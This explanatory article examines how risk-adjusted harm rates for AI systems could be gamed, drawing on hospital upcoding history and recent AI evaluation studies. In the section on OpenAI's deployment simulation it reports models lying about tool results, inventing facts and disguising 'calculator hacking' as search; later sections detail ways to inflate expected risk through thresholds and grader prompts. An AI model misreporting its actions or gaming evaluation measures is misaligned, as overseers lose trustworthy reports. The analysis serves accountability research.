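# Gaming of risk-adjusted harm rates for AI systems

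## What a risk-adjusted harm rate is and who supplies its inputs

A risk-adjusted harm rate measures how much harm an AI system causes, given how risky the requests it receives are. The provider (the organisation or team that runs the system) counts the harmful outcomes, estimates how many a reference system would have caused on the same requests, and compares the two. Hospitals have used similar figures for decades to compare death rates among patients who differ in how ill they are. AI providers mostly still report the simpler harm rate, which is harmful outcomes divided by requests handled, usually per 100,000 requests.

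Harm rates are adjusted for risk because two systems can behave equally well and still have very different rates if one receives more dangerous requests. The adjustment also creates a temptation to game the rate, because the estimate of expected harm and the count of actual harm both depend on records that the provider often keeps. Gaming means changing records or definitions so that the reported rate improves but harm does not fall.

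### Why raw rates mislead

A system's case mix is the make-up of the requests it receives, from low risk to high. Some of the best measurements of its effect come from driving. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its passengers want them late at night. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), the fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as human drivers do. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, combined state crash records with hourly traffic data. It found that between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human drivers crashed at 2.7 to 6.2 times their average rate. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of human drivers overall, so the plain average would understate the crashes to expect on Waymo's routes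 by 29% to 42%.

Language models have the same problem, with less data to resolve it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. The share of such conversations in user-submitted feedback appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models at about that time, so the models may have become worse, but different people may have started to send feedback, or users may have come to trust the system more. The raw rate is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the paper does not attribute the rise to any model.

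### How the adjustment works

An evaluator first gives every request a risk score, the estimated chance that the request will end in harm. Nobody should see the response before fixing the score, or the score would absorb the very behaviour under test. The sum of the scores over all counted requests is the expected harm, E. The evaluator then counts the harms that occurred, O, and divides O by E. An O/E ratio above 1 means more harm than expected. Multiplying by the average harm rate of the reference system turns the ratio back into a rate:

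risk-adjusted harm rate = (O / E) × reference harm rate

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 requests in a month and sorts them into two risk tiers, or groups of requests with the same score. In the reference system, 10 of every 100,000 ordinary requests and 110 of every 100,000 high-risk requests end in harm.

| Risk tier | Requests | Reference harms per 100,000 | Expected harms (E) | Observed harms (O) |
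|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900,000 | 10 | 90 | 108 |
| High-risk | 100,000 | 110 | 110 | 132 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20 | 200 | 240 |

The O/E ratio is 240 / 200 = 1.2, and the adjusted rate is 1.2 × 20 = 24 per 100,000. The provider's harm rate is 20% higher than the reference rate in each tier, at 12 per 100,000 against 10 in one and 132 against 110 in the other.

Here the raw rate is also 24 per 100,000, because the provider's case mix matches the reference's. Another provider has a system that behaves exactly like the reference, but its users send 300,000 high-risk requests and 700,000 ordinary ones. Its expected harm is 330 + 70 = 400, and it records 400 harms. Its raw rate of 40 per 100,000 is much higher than the first provider's 24, but its O/E ratio is 1.0 and its adjusted rate is 20, which correctly ranks it ahead.

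An ordinary request adds 0.0001 to E and a high-risk one adds 0.0011, whatever the outcome, while a harmful outcome adds 1 to O. If the scores are accurate, taking riskier cases does not in itself raise the ratio of O to E. In a hospital, for example, ten patients who each have a 10% risk of dying together add one expected death and, on average, one observed death, so a ratio of 1 stays at 1. Shine (2012), in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality*, argues that a hospital that takes sicker patients should see its ratio climb, because nobody's expected risk reaches 100% and a patient who dies therefore always adds more to O than to E. The worry is justified where the scores understate the risk to the sickest patients. Shine gives reasons to think that this is common: diagnostic codes capture the severity of the main illness poorly, and rival methods of adjustment often disagree. An AI provider with unusually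 hard traffic could be treated unfairly in the same way, and it would then have an honest reason to record more risk than before.

### The three inputs

For every request, the calculation needs a risk score, a decision on whether to count the request, and a verdict on whether the outcome was harmful. The score goes into E and the verdict goes into O. The inclusion decision affects both, because excluding a request removes it from the harm count and the request count.

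A provider can game the rate through each of its inputs. It can inflate the expected risk by scoring requests as riskier than they are. It can label traffic as adversarial, meaning that users were deliberately trying to make the system misbehave, to justify a higher score or an exclusion. It can also reclassify harms after they occur, into a milder category or one that does not count.

Hospitals control fewer of these inputs. A hospital writes the records used to calculate its expected deaths, so it could record patients as sicker than they are, which is called upcoding. But private companies, trade organisations and government agencies build the scoring models, and a death is hard to relabel. A language-model provider usually controls all three inputs. It owns the logs, chooses which products and users to count, writes the policy that defines harm, and runs the graders, the models or people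 that decide whether a response was harmful.

Of the three inputs, the risk score is the least developed for language models. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), by three Microsoft researchers, comes close to providing one. It analyses prompts and responses that people had rated for severity on one scale, from safe to high, in four categories: sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence. Some benign prompts drew unrequested harmful detail, so a score based only on the prompt would have predicted almost no harm from them. In a further test with 600 prompts and six models, language-model graders were not equally good at detecting risk in prompts and in responses, and calibration did not close the gap. A provider that used one grader for both would unintentionally build that imbalance into its O/E ratio.

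### How providers measure harm now

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to forecast a model's harm rate before its release. The team drew a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next response. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, then checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about the results of its tools. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. The data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

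The results are rates per 100,000 assistant turns (single responses). For GPT-5.4, the latest of the four models, rates for harmful content ranged from 3.7 for self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content. Rates for the model's own conduct ranged from 2.2 for reasoning that mentioned being tested to 322.3 for invented facts. These are raw rates, not adjusted with a risk score. Williams and colleagues instead account for case mix by running a new model on requests that an older one received.

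That design also gives a rare measurement of how much case mix matters for a chatbot. The team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. With the model and test set-up held constant, switching the conversations changed a category's rate by up to about 2.5-fold. In many categories, the rate also varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) may explain part of that.

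The sample's inclusion rules leave out Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (the company's coding agent), and all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build on the models. They also leave out users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with file attachments. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose these filters to flatter the figures, and Williams and colleagues warn that the rates best represent the traffic that remains after filtering. Still, outsiders had no say in the filters and cannot tell what the rates would be without them.

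OpenAI also controls the graders that produce the verdicts. It had changed them since first publishing GPT-5's results on one set of deliberately difficult prompts, so the team had to recompute those results. The team also found a copying error in its study plan, which listed GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 when the measured value was 267.7. The error favoured the new method, and the team corrected and disclosed it. An outsider without the logs would have had little chance of finding it.

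The forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the live one.

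The O/E ratio also depends heavily on what "expected" means. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools 206.8 times per 100,000 turns. The team had forecast a rate of 198.2 for that model, which gives an unremarkable O/E ratio of 1.04. Using the previous model's rate of 65.0 as the expected value gives a ratio of 3.2, which shows that the behaviour had become about three times as common. A provider that measured itself against its own forecast could report steady performance while its models got worse.

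OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Outside auditors don't have access to the private production logs, but they can replay public chat data with some loss of accuracy.

### Estimates from outside

Researchers without access to logs start from public reports of incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of those reports mixes up people's readiness to report, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per use. The paper borrows a method from epidemiology, estimating harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) separately and comparing how fast each grows. It applies the method to conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which it estimates rose from 4 million in 2024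 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from an estimated 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%.

This is only a partial risk adjustment, because it counts every exposure equally. The estimate is also uncertain, as Mengesha and colleagues found only a 58.6% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew. The key inputs still came from a provider, OpenAI, which had published the share of its weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models answered them badly. The team applied these figures to every other chatbot on the market.

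No language-model provider appears to publish a risk-adjusted harm rate or tie staff pay to one. Gaming of these rates is therefore mostly a future problem for AI, and most of the evidence on how people behave under them has to come from hospitals.

Waymo comes closest to being an exception. It publishes a comparison of its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance, with the human figures reweighted towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 182 observed crashes and 1,023 expected, an O/E ratio of 0.18.

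Waymo supplies only some of these inputs. Federal rules require it to report crashes, and the benchmark comes from state police records and traffic data, so others can do their own count. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did this for 2021 to 2024. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 public-road crashes that driverless-car companies had logged with the automation switched on. Even so, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports results similar to the company's own, with 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, compared with Waymo's figure of 82% for injury crashes. Mileage is the weak point because the rules do not require companies to report it, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles.

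Two US senators objected to Tesla's safety claims for Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, in a letter to the federal road-safety regulator, which Senator Markey's office (2026) released in June. They said Tesla compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older, and so raised the expected number of crashes. They said it counted a crash only if the system had been on within the previous five seconds, while the regulator's reporting rule uses 30. They also said it compared its own airbag crashes with a federal category that includes any crash after which a vehicle needed a tow, many of them milder. The senators relied on a Reuters investigation and asked the regulator to examine the claims, so these remain accusations. But all three choices would make Tesla's figure look better, and without mandatory mileage reports the regulator cannot recalculate it.

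## How hospitals raised recorded risk when judged on adjusted outcomes

Hospitals can upcode, or record a case as riskier or more severe than it was, through the comorbidities they list, which are the patient's illnesses besides the main one. A heart attack patient may also have diabetes or high blood pressure, and each extra diagnosis recorded can raise the estimated chance that the patient will die or be readmitted, which lowers the hospital's O/E ratio. Some hospitals have also upcoded by recording pneumonia as sepsis, or infections as present on admission, but comorbidities affect the risk score most directly.

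Recorded risk can also rise without gaming, because staff may start to enter real illnesses that they used to leave out (complete coding) or patients may be sicker than before. Studies differ in what they count as upcoding. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (2024), define it as "coding practices to systematically document patients to a higher severity level", which includes accurate recording as well as fraud. Only exaggerating the record is gaming, and most of the studies below could measure the rise in recorded risk but not how much of it was exaggeration.

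### New York's heart-surgery report cards

In December 1990 New York's health department published raw and risk-adjusted death rates for hospitals that performed coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked heart arteries. The newspaper Newsday then obtained the rates of named surgeons through the Freedom of Information Act, and the state began releasing those itself in 1992. Before 1994, New York and Pennsylvania were the only states with compulsory public report cards that used clinical data beyond the standard discharge summary (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003, *Is More Information Better*).

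Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) describe how the state calculated the adjusted rate. It pooled the patients of all surgeons and fitted a logistic regression that used known risk factors, but not who operated, to estimate each patient's chance of dying. It then divided each surgeon's actual death rate by the expected rate and multiplied the result by the state's average death rate, which was 2.99% for 1990 to 1992. One surgeon lost 13 of 222 patients, or 5.86%, against an expected 3.21%, for an adjusted rate of 5.45%. If the expected rate had been 4.11%, as it was for a colleague's patients, the same 13 deaths would have produced an adjusted rate of about 4.26%.

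The hospitals being judged supplied the risk factors used to adjust their own outcomes. They reported congestive heart failure, a weakening of the heart's pumping, in 1.7% of bypass patients in 1989 and 7.6% in 1991, according to Green and Wintfeld's 1995 review of the programme in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter cite this increase as an obvious example of gaming. OHE (2004), a British health-economics institute, classes it as misrepresentation in a review of the side effects of publishing outcomes. The same category includes entering an age of 115 for patients whose data were missing, which improved the risk-adjusted score.

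A simple example shows how such a change affects the O/E ratio. Suppose a hospital operates on 1,000 patients and 24 die. The model assigns a 2% risk of death to patients without heart failure and 8% to patients with it (both risks are invented). If staff record heart failure in 1.7% of patients, the model predicts about 21 deaths and the O/E ratio is 1.14, which is worse than expected. If they record it in 7.6%, the model predicts 24.6 deaths and the ratio is 0.98, although the same 24 patients died.

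Heart failure is unlikely to have become more than four times as common among surgical patients in two years, but hospitals did not necessarily invent the extra cases. Before the programme, they had little reason to record every mild case, so part of the increase may be diagnoses that doctors had always made but clerks had seldom entered.

Among the 57,187 patients who had isolated bypass surgery in New York from 1989 to 1992, the actual death rate fell from 3.52% to 2.78%, a drop of 21%. The risk-adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%. These figures imply that expected mortality rose by about 34% in three years. In proportional terms, that rise accounts for slightly more than half of the adjusted improvement, and the fall in actual deaths accounts for the rest. The 41% drop reflects a large, real improvement in surgery if patients were that much sicker, but it is roughly double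 the true improvement if hospitals were mostly recording more risk factors.

Some evidence counts against the first reading. Dranove and colleagues followed elderly patients on Medicare (the federal insurance scheme, mainly for people over 65) from 1987 to 1994, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They judged how ill patients were from Medicare claims rather than from the report cards' own risk factors. Relative to other states, bypass surgery in the two states shifted from sicker patients towards healthier ones. The team also looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals have little choice over which emergencies they treat. OHE describes the severity of illness in that group as stable in all the states compared. These findings are hard to reconcile with a 34% rise in expected deaths, but they don't rule one out, because the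 study left out younger patients and measured the shift relative to states where bypass patients may have been getting sicker.

In an anonymous postal survey of New York's heart surgeons, published in 1999, 62% of the 104 who replied said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. In a Pennsylvania survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Unlike upcoding, refusing patients changes the case mix but leaves the records truthful. Dranove and colleagues argue that it can improve a surgeon's rating because analysts can adjust only for what they observe, and a surgeon at the bedside sees more. An earlier study found no bias against high-risk patients, but it examined only people who had surgery, so it could not have detected refusals. The surveys do not show that anyone falsified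 a record. They do show that the ratings worried some surgeons enough to change whom they treated, and falsifying a record would have been easier.

But part of the improvement was real. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* summarises a study of Medicare patients in which bypass mortality fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationwide. New York also had the lowest risk-adjusted rate of any state in 1992. The comparison covers only patients aged 65 or over and stops at the end of 1992. It also cannot fully separate better surgery from healthier patients, given the shift that Dranove and colleagues found. Still, a gap of that size in actual deaths is much harder to produce through paperwork than a gap in expected deaths.

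### Penalties for readmission

The next large test was the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in March 2010 to penalise hospitals whose Medicare patients return within 30 days more often than expected. It first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Penalties started in October 2012 at up to 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments, and the maximum later rose to 3%. Risk-adjusted readmission rates fell, mostly between the law's passage and the first penalties, and the programme's supporters took this as a sign that care had improved.

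The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* describes a study by Andrew Ibrahim and his colleagues of 6,302,389 admissions between 2008 and 2014, at 3,259 hospitals subject to a programme to reduce readmissions and 1,115 that were not. The number of secondary diagnoses recorded rose by 39% at hospitals in the programme and by 20% at the others. The team attributed 63% of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions to the increase in recorded severity, which leaves a little over a third for patients returning less often.

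The researchers could not say how much of the increase was manipulation and how much was a real change in patients. One of them, Andrew Ryan, pointed out that hospitals may have under-recorded severity before the programme rather than over-recorded it afterwards. He added that health care providers and insurers have a long history of raising recorded severity when it benefits them.

Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019), proposed that a change in the electronic form for Medicare claims raised recorded risk, which could happen without any gaming by hospitals. Until 2011 the form had room for nine diagnosis codes, plus a tenth reserved for the cause of an injury. A new version had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions carried nine or ten diagnoses, which suggests that the old form was cutting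 off many lists. In January 2011, when Medicare asked hospitals to switch, 70% carried eleven or more and only 15% carried nine or ten.

To game the risk adjustment deliberately, a hospital would also have had to record more illness during earlier care, before it knew which patients would come back with pneumonia. The programme calculates risk from a patient's age, sex and diagnoses over the 12 months before the pneumonia admission, and leaves out many diagnoses that appear only during that admission.

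To measure the effect of the new form, Ody and colleagues calculated each patient's risk twice, once from all available codes and once from only the first nine on each claim. Their data covered 7,049,806 admissions for the three conditions at 3,350 hospitals from 2007 to 2014. The two versions of the risk-adjusted readmission rate were almost identical until December 2010 and then diverged.

| Period | Yearly change, all codes (percentage points) | Yearly change, first nine codes only |
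|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to March 2010 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| April 2010 to September 2012 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| October 2012 to November 2014 | −0.44 | −0.56 |

With all codes, the decline sped up by 1.04 percentage points a year after the law passed. With nine codes, it sped up by 0.54 points a year, which is 48% less. That still adds up to 1.35 points over the 30 months, so the longer form does not explain all of the faster decline.

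Ody and colleagues then questioned whether the programme had caused even that. Earlier studies had found that readmissions fell more for the targeted conditions and hospitals than for others. But the targeted groups also began with higher readmission rates, and the same proportional fall takes more points off a higher rate. If one group starts at 20% and another at 10%, and both rates fall by a tenth, the first loses two points and the second loses one. After the team allowed for this, they no longer found a difference between the targeted patients and either of two comparison groups. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or had reduced readmissions across the whole system by about half as much as earlier estimates suggested. The team acknowledges that the comparison groups are imperfect. Nobody can know exactly what hospitals would have recorded on the old form, but limiting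 patients to nine codes is a fair approximation because hospitals tended to list first the diagnoses that added the most risk.

Khera, Altaf and colleagues (2019), in *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment*, disagree about the effect of the longer form. They took about 4.8 million Medicare admissions for the same three conditions from 2008 to 2012 and counted each patient's risk factors using either nine codes or all codes, and either hospital inpatient claims alone or those plus outpatient claims and doctors' bills. With inpatient claims alone, the longer form raised the average number of risk factors by 0.9% for heart failure and by 0.6% for each of the other two conditions. Adding the other claims reduced the effect to between 0.3% and 0.6%. Most of the additional diagnoses add little to the risk of death. When the form changed, the measured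 risk of dying did not jump significantly, and the measured risk of readmission jumped only when it was calculated from inpatient claims alone.

The dispute is about which records go into the risk score. A diagnosis that didn't fit on a hospital's claim in 2010 had presumably often appeared on a doctor's bill that same year, so a longer hospital form adds little to a score that uses both. Ody and colleagues used inpatient and outpatient claims but, according to Khera and colleagues, not the full set that Medicare's official measures use. Their reconstructed rates closely matched the official ones, with a correlation of 0.92, but that comparison covers the time of the first penalties and does not test whether the two would have moved together across January 2011. On the narrow question of how the new form affected the official measure, Khera and colleagues have the better data. Several of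 them also helped design that measure, and they write that they drew on many sources partly to make gaming harder.

Their result does not show that hospital coding was accurate in general. The average number of risk factors rose over the five years by every count they used, and they could not tell which count best reflected how ill the patients were. They examined only overall trends, not differences between hospitals, so their result does not explain Ibrahim's finding that recorded diagnoses grew almost twice as fast at hospitals under the programme. The most obvious explanation is how those hospitals were paid.

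### Codes that also set the price

A hospital's diagnosis codes determine its bills as well as its expected outcomes. Since 1983 Medicare has paid most hospitals a set amount per stay according to the patient's diagnosis group, and many of those groups have up to three severity levels. A serious complication or additional illness moves the stay to a higher level and a higher payment. The comparison hospitals in the readmissions research were critical access hospitals, which are exempt from the readmission penalties. Medicare also reimburses them for their costs instead of paying by diagnosis group, so they had much less to gain from recording severity. This difference in payment, rather than the penalties, may explain some of the gap between 39% and 20%.

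Crespin and colleagues measured the extent of payment-related coding using 37.9 million discharges from 553 hospitals in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin. Between 2011 and 2019, discharges at the highest severity level rose 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 people. The average stay remained at about 4.9 days, which would be surprising if patients had become that much sicker.

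The team modeled how hospitals coded patients in the base year, given each patient's age, sex, race, insurer, length of stay and existing illnesses, and the hospital that treated them. They applied the model to later years to predict what the same coding habits would have produced. Because the coding system changed in 2015, they had to restart the model from 2016 and assume no change in between. The model predicted 19.4 per 1,000 for 2019, a rise of 13%. It did not explain about two-thirds of the actual growth, and the researchers linked this unexplained growth to $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019.

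They call the two-thirds an upper bound, because patients may have become sicker in ways that discharge data do not capture. But the true share could also be higher, because the model takes patients' recorded existing illnesses as given. The index of those illnesses rose by 14% between 2011 and 2015 and by 19% between 2016 and 2019. If hospitals were also recording these illnesses more fully, some of the 13% that the model predicted came from changes in coding.

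Heart failure was again prominent, with the largest number of additional top-severity discharges, equal to 27% of all heart-failure stays. One code, for a sudden worsening of a particular type of long-term heart failure, appeared on 2.7% of those stays in 2016 and 20.6% in 2019. Specifying the type of failure, as such codes do, qualifies the stay for the higher level. A doctor who starts writing "acute on chronic diastolic heart failure" instead of "heart failure" may be describing the patient's condition more accurately, but the hospital earns more whether or not that is so.

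These studies do not show whether hospitals exaggerated risk on purpose. Crespin and colleagues had no clinical records, so they could not tell which patients' risk hospitals had overstated. The readmissions studies also relied on claims. Showing that a hospital had exaggerated would require comparing the code with the patient's chart, and preferably with the patient's actual condition. The studies do show that a risk-adjusted trend can consist largely of changes in recording. By Ibrahim's estimate, that happened with the readmissions programme, and it could have happened in New York without any false entries.

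A hospital that raises recorded severity to earn more will also lower its adjusted readmission rate, even if no one there has thought about readmissions. Similarly, if an AI provider also used its risk labels for another purpose, such as deciding which requests get extra filtering, changing the labels for that purpose would change the expected harm and therefore the adjusted harm rate.

### What the ratings still predicted

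Although recorded risk is unreliable, New York's adjusted ratings were still useful to patients. In *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006), Jha and Epstein used data from 1989 to 2002 and found that patients who picked a hospital or surgeon rated as a top performer in the latest report available to them were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter.

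Some of that gap may not reflect skill. Avoiding patients with risks that the model missed would have given surgeons good ratings one year and good results the next. The ratings were also weak guides away from the extremes, and almost no help to a patient choosing between two surgeons in the middle of the list. Green and Wintfeld found that 46% of surgeons had moved from one half of the ranking to the other within a year. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought this inevitable when people of broadly similar ability are ranked on small numbers of deaths. Of the 17 surgeons whose results they re-examined, only three differed significantly from the state average.

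MDedge reports that Jha and Epstein found no sign that good or bad ratings changed a hospital's market share. But surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or stop practising after each report came out, which suggests that an honest record of a bad year could put a surgeon's career at risk.

The ratings could predict survival while the state's long-term trend exaggerated the improvement, because the two depend on recorded risk in different ways. A standard logistic regression assigns risks that add up to the number of deaths in the data used to fit it. Suppose every hospital starts to record heart failure four times as often, and the state refits the model on the new data. Most of the newly recorded patients are less ill than those recorded before, so the model attaches a smaller risk to the diagnosis, and total expected deaths again equal total actual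 deaths. Each hospital's ratio ends up roughly where it was. A hospital gains only by raising its recorded risk faster than the others do, and this makes the others look worse because total expected deaths are fixed.

Measuring a trend over several years requires the same standard throughout, so the model can't be refitted each year. Every additional diagnosis then raises expected deaths, and no refitting corrects for the increase. An AI provider that compares its current harm with what a fixed reference system would have caused has the same problem. It also usually has no competitors in the same dataset to compare it with, so a sudden rise in its recorded risk would be harder to notice.

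## Inflating the expected risk of AI requests

An AI provider upcodes when it gives a group of requests a risk score higher than the share of them on which the reference system would cause harm. If that share is 10 in 100,000 and the provider enters 110, expected harm (E) rises and the O/E ratio falls, but users are no safer. If the share really is 110 and the provider used to enter 10, raising the score is complete coding and makes the ratio fairer. Anyone with access to the logs can measure the right score by running the reference system on the same requests, whereas a hospital can never know for certain how another hospital's doctors would have done with the same patient.

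### Two ways to add 40 expected harms

In the running example, a provider handled 1,000,000 requests and recorded 240 harms against an expected 200. Suppose it moves 40,000 ordinary requests, 4% of its traffic, into the high-risk tier. Each adds 0.0011 to E instead of 0.0001, so the move adds 40,000 × 0.001 = 40 expected harms. The O/E ratio drops from 1.2 to 1.0.

The provider could also keep every existing score and start counting 4,000,000 trivial automated requests, such as those from a script that asks the model to reformat dates. Suppose these requests cause no harm and the scoring rules assign every request a risk of at least 1 in 100,000. At that minimum, the extra traffic adds 4,000,000 × 0.00001 = 40 expected harms, which has the same effect on the ratio.

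| Scenario | Requests | E | O | O/E | Raw rate per 100,000 | Adjusted rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1,000,000 | 200 | 240 | 1.2 | 24 | 24 |
| 40,000 ordinary requests in the high-risk tier | 1,000,000 | 240 | 240 | 1.0 | 24 | 20 |
| 4,000,000 extra trivial requests | 5,000,000 | 240 | 240 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 20 |

Both changes bring the provider level with the reference system, although its system still causes harm 20% more often on the original requests.

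Borderline requests are the easiest to move to the higher-risk tier. The two tiers have scores of 10 and 110 per 100,000, and many requests fall in between. A provider that moves a request with a true risk of 40 per 100,000 can fairly say that it is riskier than ordinary requests, yet the move adds the full 0.001 to the provider's expected harms. The ordinary tier's average of 10 already included that request, so the provider has counted its extra risk twice.

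Evaluators can also have a sound statistical reason to set a minimum score. An evaluator who finds no harm in 300,000 trivial requests cannot conclude that the risk is zero, and a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit at 3 / 300,000, or 1 per 100,000. That limit is reasonable for deciding what to filter, but adding it up over four million requests overstates the total risk because every error is in the same direction. A provider could benefit from this by accident, for example by launching an autocomplete feature that calls the model at every pause in typing.

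### How a provider can raise the scores

The simplest method is to lower the threshold for the high-risk tier. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a moderation model that rates content from 0 to 100, with cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. Content that scores 45 is unsafe under a strict or moderate policy and safe under a loose one. The test set contains 4,000 prompts and responses in five levels of severity. Half are benign and the rest are spread evenly over the other four levels, so a strict policy marks 50% of the items as unsafe, a moderate policy 37.5% and a loose policy 25%. The levels are also open to dispute, since human annotators agreed with 69.9% of the labels that a language model proposed for the prompts.

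Providers move such boundaries for reasons unrelated to harm rates. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic uses these filters to calculate expected harm. If a provider did, a student's question about cell division might count as high-risk at launch and ordinary a few months later, and E would change whenever the filter did.

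A scoring prompt also needs a rule for doubtful cases. "Choose high when unsure" suits a filter, because missing a dangerous request is usually worse than raising a false alarm. In a harm rate, the same rule adds 0.001 to E for every doubtful request. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a rule can matter, though in a different setting. In this study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, Claude Opus 5 reviewed the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject a suspected error if rejection was at all defensible, and to reject when uncertain. It confirmed 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor or arguable. Every verdict that changed went from rejected to confirmed. Using another company's model under the strict instruction raised the share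 only to 17.8%. The two instructions differed in more than their treatment of doubt, so the default rule accounts for only part of the gap.

Rewording a grading prompt can change the results even when no change in the standard is intended. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 grading prompts with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each one to grade the answers of six models, including its own, to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. Prompts that differed only in surface wording produced gaps of up to 20.1 percentage points. Some of the strictest prompts called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist", while milder ones used phrases such as "senior AI safety evaluator".

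The effect was uneven. Verdicts on copyright moved by up to 39.6 points and those on chemical and biological topics by 4.3, while those on harassment did not change. The rate for GPT-4.1 changed by only 2.1 points. Zhang tested verdicts on responses, not risk scores for requests, but a model that scores requests also applies a written definition to a text. A provider could probably inflate risk scores most where people disagree about what counts as harmful.

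Account and context features can raise scores across the board. In Zeng and Zhang (2026), *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, models estimated the chance that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. With the current evidence held fixed, raising an earlier risk estimate supplied with it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points. When the model received its own previous assessment, its estimates rose by 9.5 points on average, but it became no better at telling which patients would need a ventilator. Neutral information left the estimates unchanged. The main model was small and did little better than chance at the task, so a stronger one may be less affected. But if a provider includes past alarms in its scoring, one false alarm could raise an account's scores for months.

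Some context does reveal risk. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 model rated health and financial advice from three chatbots on a seven-point safety scale. Without information about the user, the advice averaged about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers averaged 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Profiles of users with low vulnerability left the rating at 5 or raised it towards 6. A provider can therefore inflate E without entering false facts, by adding features that signal danger and leaving out reassuring ones.

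Retraining a scorer can also inflate expected risk. Harm is rare in random traffic, so developers have good reason to train on flagged conversations. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested a similar practice on models that predict whether ovarian tumours are malignant. About 20% of the tumours were malignant, but the researchers balanced some training sets so that malignant and benign cases were equally common. The models trained on balanced data ranked patients no better than the others, but overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly four.

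When harms are rare, a much smaller imbalance is enough to inflate expected risk. If a developer gives harmful examples 20% more weight than they have in real traffic, a standard logistic model will raise each low risk score by about 20%, which takes E in the running example from 200 to 240. Full balancing would be easy to notice, because an ordinary request with a risk of 10 per 100,000 would receive a score of about 33%. Rescaling the scores to match how often harm occurs in ordinary traffic corrects the inflation. But a developer who checks only how well the model ranks requests would see no reason to rescale, because the ranking is as good as before.

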